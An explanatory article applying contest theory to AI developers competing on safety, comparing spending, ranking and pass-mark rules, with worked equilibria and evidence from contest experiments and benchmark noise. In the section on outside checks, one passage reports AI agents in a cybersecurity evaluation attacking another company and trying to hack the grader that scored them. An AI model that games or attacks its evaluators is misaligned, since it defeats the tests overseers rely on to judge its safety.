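# Competition between AI developers when the reward goes to the one verified safest

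## What does it mean for AI developers to compete on verified safety?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They compete for customers, investors, staff and government contracts, and researchers usually model this competition as a race. For example, most of the earlier models that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on are about how fast firms choose to advance. In a race, a rival may overtake a developer while it spends time on safety work (testing a system, correcting dangerous behaviour, guarding against misuse).

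A *safety contest* is a competition that awards a prize to the developer judged safest. Developers don't get back what they invested, even if they win. The *prize* is whatever the winner gains, such as customers, a contract, permission to deploy a system, lighter supervision or a better reputation. How much safety the contest produces depends on how the judge picks the winner, especially whether the judge counts what developers spend or checks what they have built.

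### Three ways to award one prize

Suppose two developers, A and B, both want a contract to supply an AI system to a national health service, and only one can get it.

If the health service signs with whichever developer finishes first, the competition is a *speed race*. Safety work takes time and doesn't help win the contract, so each developer has a reason to cut it, and each cut gives the rival a reason to do the same. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an influential model of this spiral, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it.

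Alternatively, the health service could favour the developer that spends more on safety. Under this *spending rule*, the judge counts inputs (money, staff and computing power). Spending more need not guarantee the contract. Economists use a *contest success function* to turn all developers' investments into each one's chance of winning. In one common form, a developer's chance equals its share of total spending. If A spends €3 million and B spends €1 million, A has a 75 per cent chance of winning; if B then matches A, the odds are even. In another form, the bigger spender always wins, even if the difference is one euro.

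The health service could instead hire an outside body to examine both systems, and sign with the developer whose system the body finds safer. Under this *verification rule*, spending helps a developer only if it makes the system safer, and that is uncertain. A may spend €3 million on a method that doesn't work while B finds a better one for €1 million. B would then win the contract, even though a spending rule would have made A the favourite.

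A buyer that relies on verification also has to decide what happens when neither system scores well. Say the outside body gives A's system 55 out of 100 and B's 40. Under a *ranking rule*, the highest scorer always wins, so A gets the contract. Under a *pass-mark rule* with the standard fixed at 70, nobody gets it. Medicine roughly follows a pass-mark rule. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) contrasts vaccine developers, who can profit only once they have shown evidence of safety, with the winners of an AI race, who in most cases can deploy without it.

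### The collective action problem

Game theorists predict what A and B will do by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a speed race can have this structure. The prize is worth 10, and each of the two developers is either careful or hasty. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one is hasty, it always wins. Haste also lowers a developer's payoff by an expected 2 because of lawsuits and lost reputation. Care takes longer but carries no such penalty. Developer A's payoff comes first in each cell.

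| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **A is hasty** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B is careful, A earns 8 by being hasty and 5 by being careful. If B is hasty, A earns 3 by being hasty and nothing by being careful. A therefore chooses haste in both cases, and so does B. Mutual haste is the only Nash equilibrium, and each developer earns 3 instead of the 5 it would earn if both were careful.

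Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave an early statement of this problem for AI companies. All three worked at OpenAI. They call it a collective action problem: everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, yet each company believes that defecting is in its own interest. To "cooperate", in their usage, is to keep up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. If *p* is the probability that A assigns to B's cooperating, A cooperates when

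*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

where *a* is A's payoff when both are careful, *b* when only A is careful, *c* when only A is hasty, and *d* when both are hasty. From this inequality Askell and colleagues read off five things that favour cooperation: more trust that the other side will reciprocate, a larger gain from mutual care, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from being hasty alone, and a worse outcome when everyone is hasty.

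Trust comes first on their list, but it makes no difference with the numbers in the table above, because the condition becomes 5*p* > 5*p* + 3, which no value of *p* satisfies. Haste raises A's chance of winning by one half, a gain of 5, whatever B does, so A becomes careful only if the expected loss from haste rises from 2 to more than 5. Trust starts to matter if mutual care brings an extra benefit, perhaps because customers come to rely on the whole industry. If *a* rises from 5 to 9, the condition becomes 9*p* > 5*p* + 3, so A is careful if it thinks B is more than 75 per cent likely to be careful too. Mutual care and mutual haste are then both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the developers expect of each other.

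If the contract instead goes to the developer with the safer system and the original numbers stay the same, a careful developer is certain to beat a hasty one, so being the only hasty developer yields −2 instead of 8. Being careful now yields 7 more than being hasty whatever the rival does, and mutual care becomes the only equilibrium. This is the appeal of a safety contest, but the example favors such a contest by assuming that care costs no money and always makes a system safer, and that the judge never errs.

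Askell and colleagues deliberately err in the other direction. They assume at least a moderate advantage to moving first, while granting that late entrants often do better. They treat companies as driven only by profit, though they do not believe this. Their table describes a single encounter, although rivals who meet repeatedly find it easier to cooperate. Perhaps the most useful part for thinking about prizes is their explanation of why drug companies do not race to the bottom. Regulation, liability and customers make those companies bear more of the cost of their own failures. AI developers bear less of it, because buyers can rarely tell how safe a system is and because much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. Askell and colleagues mention a reward for responsible development as one way to change the payoffs, but a buyer or regulator who offers one has the same difficulty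 telling how safe a system is.

### What an outside check can establish

An outside body can test the system itself by setting it tasks, trying to provoke dangerous behaviour and recording what happens. Of the available checks, this comes closest to measuring a result, but testers see only a sample because, as Askell and colleagues point out, an AI system can receive too many different inputs for anyone to try them all. A system may also interfere with its own test. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act with some independence, attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the agents tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their performance.

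An audit examines the developer's practices instead. In the same essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that each leading company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, much as some banking regulators place supervisors inside banks. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. In a passage that The Indian Express quoted in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he writes that they could check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. That is useful to know, but a company can follow its practices exactly and still release a dangerous system if the practices were inadequate. Such an audit is largely a check on inputs, even though an outsider carries it out, and a prize for the best audited practices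 would fall somewhere between a spending rule and a verification rule.

The remaining option is a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Usually the developer writes it and independent reviewers look for gaps. A safety case can draw on both tests and audits, and the developer must explain in it why a good test score is evidence of safety. But a single weak premise can undermine the argument, and reviewers may overlook a hazard that the developer never thought of.

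All of these checks provide evidence of safety, but none proves it. Under a verification rule, the developer with the best verified result wins, even if another developer's system is safer.

### Investing separately and investing together

The word "cooperation" can refer to two different arrangements, which causes some confusion here. One is *joint investment*, the outcome in which every developer invests in its own safety. The developers need not talk to one another and may remain fierce rivals. This outcome is labelled "mutual care" in the table. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), which summarizes the argument in Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's paper, states that developers cooperate in this sense by taking appropriate precautions while still competing.

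*Pooled research* is safety research that rivals carry out or pay for together. OpenAI lists it as one of four strategies for making cooperation more likely, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends it as a way for companies to avoid a race to the bottom. Suppose A and B each need a method for detecting when a system deceives its users, and developing one costs €4 million. If each develops its own, they spend €8 million in total and have two methods, one of which may be better. If they pool the work, they spend €4 million in total, but they share a single method, which gives neither an edge in a contest to be safest.

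Developers face this choice in the *pre-competitive phase*, the period before rival systems meet in the market, when they can still invest in safety separately or together. This phase has a clear end in a model with one prize, but it may not in actual AI development. Askell and colleagues note that companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead of each other. If so, a pre-competitive phase would recur before each new generation of systems, while the previous generation was already on sale.

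### Race to the bottom, race to the top

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says a race to the bottom begins "when safety becomes a competitive disadvantage". AI companies have voiced this worry for years. OpenAI's Charter expresses concern about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most tasks). In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the companies' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more cautiously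 that firms investing heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages" against firms that put speed first.

Anthropic is the main proponent of the claim that competition can improve safety. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists among the company's values a "race to the top" in which developers "must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". Amodei said in September 2026 that his aim was to "make safety something on which AI companies compete".

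Two months later, Amodei (2026) described the mechanism more fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He distinguishes this from a rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He also concedes that a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, but that its lead speeds up the whole field.

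This is one interested party's recollection, and a rival's interest in a practice does not show that its systems became safer. The process Amodei describes also differs from a contest on verified safety. Recruits reward a company for its reputation, even if no outside body has checked it. Much of the benefit also comes from other developers adopting safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, but a developer that publishes its techniques gives up the lead that a prize for the safest system would reward. The embedded evaluators would bring the race to the top closer to a verified contest, provided that customers, recruits or regulators act on the evaluators' findings.

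In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but distrusts his remedy. He observes that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race, and he questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Competition on verified safety needs someone to do the verifying, and Karpf's doubt applies especially to a verifier that the developers choose.

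The two claims about competition can both be true, even in a single market, because they concern different rewards. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because the other firms and their customers keep part of the value that its safety work creates.

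## How much do rivals invest when spending on safety decides the winner?

Under a spending rule, the health service compares what A and B spend on safety, so how much each should spend depends on how much it expects the other to spend. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the standard model of this situation in 1980, for people who spend money to win a political favour. His model doesn't cover safety or AI, so what follows applies general contest theory to AI developers and doesn't prove anything about how they behave. The model still fits closely because his contestants, like A and B, don't get back what they spend.

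### The lottery contest

In Tullock's model, developer *i* wins with probability

*p*ᵢ = *x*ᵢʳ / (*x*₁ʳ + *x*₂ʳ + … + *x*ₙʳ)

where *x*ᵢ is what developer *i* spends, *n* is the number of developers, and *r* is a positive number that determines how much differences in spending matter. When *r* = 1, chances are proportional to spending, and economists speak of a lottery contest, because each euro works like one ticket in a draw.

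A developer to which the prize is worth *V* expects to earn *p*ᵢ*V* − *x*ᵢ. Let *S* stand for the sum in the denominator. One more euro then raises the developer's chance of winning by about *r*·*x*ᵢʳ⁻¹·(*S* − *x*ᵢʳ)/*S*², and multiplying this by *V* gives the expected benefit. The developer should keep spending until the benefit of another euro has fallen to exactly one euro:

*V*·*r*·*x*ᵢʳ⁻¹·(*S* − *x*ᵢʳ)/*S*² = 1

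If all the developers are alike, they all spend the same amount *x*, so *S* equals *n*·*x*ʳ. The condition shrinks to *r*(*n* − 1)*V*/(*n*²*x*) = 1, which gives

*x* = *r*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*²

Suppose the contract is worth €100 million to each of two developers and *r* = 1. (Amounts from here on are in millions of euros unless another currency is given.) Each developer then spends 25 for an even chance of winning 100, so its expected profit is 25. If developer A raised its budget to 30, its chance of winning would rise to 54.5 per cent, but its expected profit would fall to 24.5. If it cut its budget to 20, its expected profit would be 24.4. Neither change raises A's expected profit, so spending 25 each is a Nash equilibrium. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, notes that a lottery contest between identical players has no other.

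| Developers | Each spends | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

More rivals raise total spending on safety but lower what each developer spends. Which figure matters depends on who benefits from the work. If developers publish what they learn, the total is a reasonable guide. If they keep it to themselves and only the winner's system goes into hospitals, patients benefit only from what the winner spent, which is 16 when five developers compete and 25 when two do.

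### How decisive spending is

The economist Ewerhart calls *r* the decisiveness parameter. If A spends twice as much as B, A wins 59 per cent of the time when *r* is 0.5, 67 per cent when *r* is 1, 80 per cent when *r* is 2 and 97 per cent when *r* is 5. A low *r* describes a judge who also cares about other things, such as price, or who can't easily tell the two budgets apart.

Equilibrium spending rises in proportion to *r*. Two developers spend 12.5 each when *r* is 0.5, and 50 each when *r* is 2. When *r* is 2, their combined spending equals the value of the prize, so neither expects a profit.

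The formula fails when *r* is above 2. For *r* = 3 it gives budgets of 75 each for a prize of 100. A developer that paid 75 for an even chance of winning 100 would expect to lose 25, so it would do better to spend nothing. But if A spends nothing, B can win with a tiny budget, which gives A a reason to spend again, so no fixed pair of budgets is stable. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, proved that an equilibrium still exists, in which each rival picks its budget at random according to set probabilities (a *mixed strategy*). They also proved that two rivals together never spend more than the prize on average, whatever the value of *r*. With more developers the formula fails at a lower *r*. Baye, de Vries and Kovenock (1999), in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, put the limit at *n*/(*n* − 1) for *n*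 developers, which is 1.25 for five.

The correction changed how economists read an early experiment by Millner and Pratt, in which pairs of people competed for $8 with *r* = 3. Participants spent $3.34 each on average, which looked far too cautious compared with the $6 predicted by the faulty formula. But each pair spent 84 per cent of the prize on average, which Baye and colleagues show is consistent with the mixed equilibrium.

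The value of the contract therefore limits how much safety spending the health service can get. Weighing budgets more strictly can increase spending, but rational developers won't on average spend more than the contract is worth to them. If making a medical AI system safe costs 300, a contract worth 100 won't pay for it.

### When one developer wants the prize more

Now suppose the contract is worth 100 to A and only 50 to B, perhaps because A could use it to win hospitals in other countries, and *r* is still 1. A's condition becomes 100·*x*_B/(*x*_A + *x*_B)² = 1, and B's becomes 50·*x*_A/(*x*_A + *x*_B)² = 1. The denominators are the same, so 100·*x*_B = 50·*x*_A, and A spends twice as much as B. Putting *x*_A = 2*x*_B into A's condition gives 100/(9*x*_B) = 1, so B spends about 11.1 and A about 22.2. A wins two times in three and expects a profit of 44.4, while B expects 5.6.

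If developer A values the contract at 100 and developer B values it at 50, both spend less than they would against a rival that valued it equally. Two developers that valued it at 100 would spend 25 each, and two that valued it at 50 would spend 12.5 each. B holds back because the contract is worth less to it and A's higher spending makes each euro B spends less likely to win it. A can then spend less too, because it is already likely to win and spending more would hardly change its chances. If the contract were worth only 10 to B and still 100 to A, A would spend 8.3 and B 0.8.

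Unequal costs have the same effect as unequal prizes. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, point out that dividing a player's whole payoff by a constant leaves its best choice unchanged. If B values the contract at 100 but each euro in its safety budget costs it two because it has to borrow on bad terms, it will choose the same budget as a developer that values the contract at 50. Contestants may also differ in bargaining power and returns to effort (Dari-Mattiacci, 2013). Leading AI companies differ in most of these ways, so the figures for equal rivals are probably too high for them.

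### When the highest spender always wins

As *r* grows without limit, the contest turns into an *all-pay auction*, in which the highest spender always wins and everyone pays. Suppose B spends 40. A can win by spending 41, B would then prefer 42, and so on until the budgets approach 100 and one developer would do better spending nothing. The other can then cut its budget to almost nothing, and the bidding starts again.

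The only equilibrium between two equal developers is again random. Baye and colleagues show that each picks a budget between 0 and *V*, with every amount equally likely. To see why this is stable, suppose *V* is 100 and B chooses this way. If A spends *x*, it outspends B with probability *x*/100, so its expected winnings are *x*, the same as its spending. Every budget from 0 to 100 gives A an expected profit of zero, so A has no reason to prefer one to another. Companies don't set safety budgets at random, but a random budget can represent one that the rival can't predict.

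Each developer spends 50 on average in the all-pay auction, so together they spend 100, twice as much as in the lottery contest. The higher average suggests that the all-pay auction is better for the public, but the amounts vary a great deal. According to Baye and colleagues, the two together spend more than the prize is worth in half of these contests. In one contest out of 25, both spend less than 20, and the health service then buys a system whose developer has done little safety work.

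Adding equal rivals doesn't raise total spending here. The total averages 100 in every equilibrium, and in some equilibria only two developers spend anything. A gap in how much the contract is worth to each rival also cuts spending more than in the lottery contest. If the contract is worth 100 to A and 50 to B, B never spends more than 50, so A has no need to either. A picks an amount between 0 and 50 at random, while B spends nothing half the time and picks in the same way otherwise. On average A spends 25 and B 12.5. The gap cuts total spending from 100 to 37.5, compared with a drop from 50 to 33.3 in the lottery contest. A third developer to which the contract is worth less than 50 spends nothing.

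### An all-pay contest for general intelligence

*The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018; journal version 2020) models AI development as an all-pay contest. Teams invest in research and development to be first to build an AGI, which the paper describes as potentially world-dominating. The model starts from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race, in which a team's score is its capability minus its safety precautions.

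Naudé and Dimitri conclude that only the most competitive teams will take part, and that there will probably never be many because AGI is so difficult to build. They welcome this because AGI becomes harder to control as more teams compete. An intermediate prize, for an achievement short of AGI, would raise investment and the quality of the eventual system. It would also make AGI more likely to arrive and make public control more urgent. They recommend taxing AI and using public procurement, which they expect to reduce the reward for winning, raise the investment needed to compete and encourage teams to cooperate.

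In their model, the prize goes to whoever invents AGI, so the conclusions don't carry over directly to a prize for safety, and two of them reverse. When a team leaves the AGI race, there is one fewer team that might build something dangerous, but a developer that gives up on a safety contest can keep selling its system and has one less reason to make it safe. A tax that shrinks the prize discourages racing in their model, but in a safety contest it would discourage spending on safety.

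### Who gains from the spending

Developers have good reason to dislike a spending rule. Suppose A and B can each spend either nothing or 25 in the lottery contest, and the health service picks the winner by coin toss if neither spends anything. Their expected profits are as follows, with A's first.

| | B spends 0 | B spends 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends 0** | 50, 50 | 0, 75 |
| **A spends 25** | 75, 0 | 25, 25 |

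Spending on safety earns A an extra 25 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore spend, and each ends up 25 poorer with the same even chance of winning as if neither had spent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the speed race, except that each developer's best choice is now to invest in safety, even though both would prefer that neither did.

Tullock and his successors mostly regarded such spending as waste, since lobbyists who outbid each other for a favour produce nothing. Sheremeta notes an exception for research and patent races, where society may want the extra spending because other people benefit from the research. Safety spending could be another. Suppose each euro spent on safety spares patients and others harm worth three euros. The two developers' combined spending of 50 then prevents harm worth 150, which leaves society 100 better off after subtracting that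 spending. If each euro prevents only 50 cents' worth of harm, society loses 25.

The result depends on how much safety the money buys, and the contest does nothing to improve that. Money probably buys safety quite reliably where the methods exist and only need more staff or computing power, as with running known tests on more versions of a system. But doubling the budget may achieve very little where nobody yet knows how to detect a certain kind of dangerous behaviour.

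### Budgets that buy no safety

A spending rule also gives developers a reason to reduce how much safety their spending buys, because only the amount they report helps them win. The cheapest way to raise that amount is to relabel money they would have spent anyway. For example, engineers who teach a system to follow instructions more reliably make it easier to sell and arguably safer, so a developer can record their salaries as either product or safety spending.

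In the lottery contest, relabelled money replaces real safety spending. Suppose A and B can each relabel 10. Each then adds only 15 in new spending to reach the 25 it wants the judge to see, so their combined real spending falls from 50 to 30. If each can relabel 30, neither has reason to add more, because another euro would raise its expected winnings by only about 83 cents. The judge then sees safety budgets totalling 60, more than in the honest contest, although the developers have spent nothing extra on safety.

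If only A can relabel 30 of its ordinary engineering spending as safety spending, A spends nothing extra and still wins 55 per cent of the time, while B spends almost 25 in new money. Relabelling favours large companies, which have more ordinary engineering work to reclassify.

Some real spending does nothing to improve safety. Suppose A has spent 25 on safety, and B discovers a method that makes its own system just as safe for 5. Under a spending rule with *r* = 1, A would win 83 per cent of the time. B's best reply is to spend another 20 on anything the judge will count, such as repeating tests that its system has already passed. Unlike relabelling, this uses up staff and computing power that could have done something useful.

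An auditor could catch some of these tricks by strictly defining what counts as safety work. Relabelling would become harder, but developers would move their money into whatever met the definition, and methods the auditor had never heard of would earn no credit. Judging by results avoids this particular problem, since a judge who measures how safe a system is doesn't need to classify the spending.

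### What people do in laboratory contests

Experiments suggest that real contestants may spend more than the theory predicts. In a typical experiment, each participant receives some money, decides how much to spend on a chance of winning a prize, and repeats the contest over many rounds. Sheremeta reviewed 30 experiments with lottery contests between equals. In 28 of them, participants spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount, by between 10 and 256 per cent, and the median excess across all 30 was 72 per cent. In several experiments the average participant lost money. Sheremeta reports that people overspend in all-pay auctions too, and his broader survey with Emmanuel Dechenaux and Dan Kovenock covers other kinds of contest.

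The median is a poor guide to a contest between two AI developers, because the excess depends heavily on the number of contestants. In an experiment Sheremeta describes, Lim and colleagues found an excess of 30 per cent with two contestants, 61 per cent with four and 230 per cent with nine. Using all 30 experiments, Sheremeta estimates an excess of about 22 per cent for two contestants who start with as much money as the prize is worth and face a new opponent each round. On that estimate, A and B would each spend about 30 instead of 25.

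Simple mistakes explain part of the excess. Confused participants who pick an amount at random will spend more on average if they have more money available. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four and a prize of 120, for which the equilibrium is 22.5. Participants who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0. However, Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, report that in the pooled data the excess first rises and then falls as participants' starting money increases relative to the prize.

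Mistakes are also hard to unlearn because they reduce expected profit only slightly. In the two-developer example, a developer that spends 40 against a rival's 25 overspends by 60 per cent, yet its expected profit falls only from 25 to 21.5. In most experiments, participants see only whether they won, so a lucky win can make a bad decision look good.

Many people also like to win. When Sheremeta offered participants a prize of zero, more than 40 per cent still paid for a chance to win it, and those who paid more for it tended to pay more for real prizes. Others care about coming out ahead of their rivals, even at some cost to themselves. Another explanation is that people overrate small chances of winning, but they also underrate large ones, so this explanation implies too little spending when there are only two contestants.

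It is hard to say how much of this applies to AI companies. A board that reviews a safety budget for weeks should make fewer mistakes than a volunteer in a laboratory. But a founder may well be more eager than a volunteer to beat a rival. People in these experiments also spend more freely when they were given the money than when they had to earn it. Executives who spend their investors' money could be in a similar position, though no experiment in Sheremeta's review tests this.

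However, when Cason and colleagues let two contestants talk before choosing how much to spend, the contestants usually agreed to spend close to nothing, since they could then share the prize money without paying to compete for it. AI developers in a safety contest would have the same reason to agree on small safety budgets, and any forum where they meet to discuss safety research would give them an opportunity to do so.

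## What changes when a verified result decides the winner, and when do both invest?

In one important case, switching from a spending rule to a verification rule does not change how much either developer spends.

### When judging results changes little

In a simple model, safety research is a series of attempts. Each attempt costs €1 million and produces a version of the system whose safety is a matter of luck. Each developer submits its safest version, and the outside body picks the safer of the two without error. *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1999) models research contests of this kind.

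If A makes 30 attempts and B makes 10, each of the 40 is equally likely to turn out best. A made three quarters of them, so it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, the same as if the judge had compared budgets of 30 and 10 in Tullock's lottery contest. In general, a developer that makes *z*ᵢ attempts at a cost of *c*ᵢ each expects to earn

*V*·*z*ᵢ/(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ) − *c*ᵢ·*z*ᵢ

If the contract is worth 100 and each attempt costs 1, A and B each make 25 attempts, so each spends 25, as in the lottery contest. Fullerton and McAfee prove that a given set of contestants has only one equilibrium.

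Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, identified conditions under which such research contests, patent races and Tullock's contest are the same game, so results about one apply to the others. The equivalence holds for A and B only if their attempts are independent and equally promising whoever makes them, every attempt costs the same, the prize has a fixed value, and the judge always recognises the best version. A patent race fits if each developer's breakthrough arrives at random, at a rate proportional to its spending, and delay doesn't reduce the prize's value. Each developer's chance of being first is then its share of total spending.

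If later attempts cost more than earlier ones, the competition matches a different Tullock contest. For example, if a developer has to quadruple its budget to double its attempts, its chance of winning depends on the square root of what it spends. This matches Tullock's contest with *r* = 0.5, in which each developer spends 12.5.

Verification matters more when one developer finds a cheaper method. If each attempt costs developer A 1 unit and developer B 0.2, both spend about 13.9 units in equilibrium. That buys 14 attempts for A and 69 for B, and B wins five times in six. If the winner were decided by spending instead, B would get no credit for its cheaper method.

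The health service also gets a slightly better system for the same total spending, because it can choose the best of all 50 attempts. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of 50 averages 98. If the judge picked a developer on its budget alone, the health service would choose from only that developer's 25 attempts, and the best of those averages 96.

Under a ranking rule, however, A and B invest the same amount no matter how hard it is to make a system safe, because only their relative positions matter. Each makes 25 attempts even if just one attempt in 1,000 produces a system safe enough for hospitals. The chance that any of the 50 attempts succeeds is then about 5 per cent, but A or B still wins the contract.

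A head start can end the research. If A begins with a system that beats slightly more than 99 in 100 of the versions a new attempt would produce, B's first attempt has less than a 1 per cent chance of winning a contract worth 100, so its expected value is less than the 1 it costs. Fullerton and McAfee show that in this situation neither side does any further research, and A wins with the system it already has.

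They also show that a buyer who wants a given amount of research should usually invite only two contestants, if it can charge them an entry fee. When the contestants are identical, the fees return their expected profits to the buyer. The buyer therefore ends up paying for the research plus every entrant's fixed costs, and the total fixed cost is lowest with two entrants. This advice assumes that all developers draw on the same pool of ideas. If a third developer has a different approach to safety, inviting it may be worth the extra fixed cost.

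### How an unreliable check weakens the incentive

An outside body that tests only a sample of each system's behaviour will sometimes rank the less safe system first. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, built the standard model of such errors to explain why companies let employees compete for promotion. When the model is applied to A and B, each system's score equals *x*, the safety its developer has added, plus a random error. Adding *x* points of safety costs the developer *C*(*x*).

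One more point of safety changes the outcome only if the two scores would otherwise have been within a point of each other. Let *g* be the probability density of the difference between the two errors. Two equal developers add the same amount of safety in equilibrium, so an extra point raises either one's chance of winning by about *g*(0). Each keeps adding safety until the next point costs as much as it is expected to bring in:

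*C*′(*x*) = *V*·*g*(0)

If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, *g*(0) is 1/(2σ√π). With a contract worth 100, a cost of *x*²/2 and a standard deviation of 10 points, an extra point raises the chance of winning by 2.8 percentage points, so each developer adds about 2.8 points of safety at a cost of 4. If the standard deviation is 20, each adds only 1.4 points at a cost of 1.

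Developers earn more when the check is less precise. When the standard deviation doubles, each still wins half the time, but its expected profit rises from 46 to 49. A and B therefore share an interest in an imprecise check, even if neither tries to deceive the judge.

The same equation applies whether the randomness comes from the judge's mistakes or from luck in research, but the consequences for patients are very different. The winner is on average safer than the loser only if the luck is in the research. If that luck has a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two equally funded systems is on average 5.6 points safer than a typical one, which is twice what each developer adds by investing. A health service may therefore gain more safety from choosing the better system than from the investment that the contest encourages.

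Lazear and Rosen also argue that an employer who can observe effort cheaply and reliably should pay for effort, because workers then bear less risk. Rewarding output makes sense when effort is hard to monitor and workers would otherwise shirk. Safety spending is partly observable, but an accountant can't easily tell useful safety work from other work relabelled as safety. Their reasoning therefore favours judging developers by results, although safety results are hard to measure too.

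Researchers have measured some of this error in tests of existing AI models. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranks six models by how rarely they give harmful answers, once for each of 12 versions of the instructions given to the judge that grades the answers. On average, any two of the rankings disagree on only one in 18 pairs of models. The safest and least safe models keep their places, while several in the middle swap places. The judge grades the same answers each time, so the comparison doesn't measure any variation from asking the models the questions again.

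*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) finds larger shifts among small language models. There are several defensible ways to score ambiguous answers, and on three of the paper's four sets of safety tests, the ranking changes substantially depending on which one the scorer uses. The ranking is fairly stable on the fourth, where fewer answers are ambiguous. These tests can probably separate a careful developer from a negligent one, but the scoring method might decide a close contest between two careful developers.

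Better measurement doesn't always lead to more investment. In the example with a cost of *x*²/2, a standard deviation below about 2.8 would require each developer to add more than 10 points of safety, at a cost of more than 50. Since each expects to win only 50, it would do better to add nothing. No fixed level of investment is then stable, and the contest begins to resemble the all-pay auction, with its random budgets. Lazear and Rosen remark that contests are feasible only when chance plays a significant part.

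*The limits of meritocracy* (Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy, 2022) finds that a very accurate ranking reduces output when contestants are similar enough. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) reports that for two contestants the best amount of noise in this model is the smallest that still allows an equilibrium in which both take part. With the numbers above, that is a standard deviation of just over 2.8, at which each developer adds almost 10 points. Today's safety tests are probably far from too accurate, so for now a buyer who improves them should get more investment.

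Both developers invest less when one starts far ahead. If A starts 20 points ahead and the standard deviation is 10, one more point is unlikely to change the result, so both add only about 1.0 instead of 2.8. A standard deviation of 14 would raise this to 1.2 because B would again have a realistic chance. Morgan and colleagues attribute the lower investment to B's discouragement and A's complacency, which also reduce investment in the lottery contest between unequal rivals.

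The kind of error matters as well as its size. Suppose a check's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points nine times in ten and 30 points otherwise. The overall standard deviation is just under 10, yet each developer adds 7.9 points instead of 2.8, because a small improvement can still decide the contest most of the time. Drugov and Ryvkin prove more generally that the variance of the errors doesn't determine how hard contestants work. Tullock's contest is a special case of their model in which a low *r* corresponds to large errors, so a judge who weighs budgets loosely weakens the incentive in the same way as one who measures safety badly.

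### Two developers under three rules

The following example compares the three rules using invented numbers. A and B each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to invest in safety at a cost of *c*. The outside body passes a system with probability *p* = 0.8 if its developer invested and *q* = 0.2 if it didn't, and the two results are independent. The contract is worth *V* = 100.

Under the spending rule, the contract goes to the developer that invested. If both or neither invested, a coin toss decides the winner. Under the ranking rule, the contract goes to the developer whose system passed, with the winner chosen by coin toss if both systems pass or both fail. The pass-mark rule works like the ranking rule, except that nobody gets the contract if both systems fail. A developer invests when doing so adds more than *c* to its expected winnings.

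Investing raises A's chance of winning from zero to one half if B also invests, and from one half to one if B doesn't. The gain is *V*/2, or 50, in both cases, so both developers invest if the cost *c* is below 50 and neither does if it is above 50.

Under the ranking rule, A wins outright with probability *a*(1 − *b*) and wins half the ties, where *a* and *b* are the two developers' chances of passing. A's overall chance of winning is therefore 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2. Investing raises *a* from *q* to *p*, which is worth (*p* − *q*)*V*/2, or 30, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both invest if investing costs less than 30, and neither does if it costs more.

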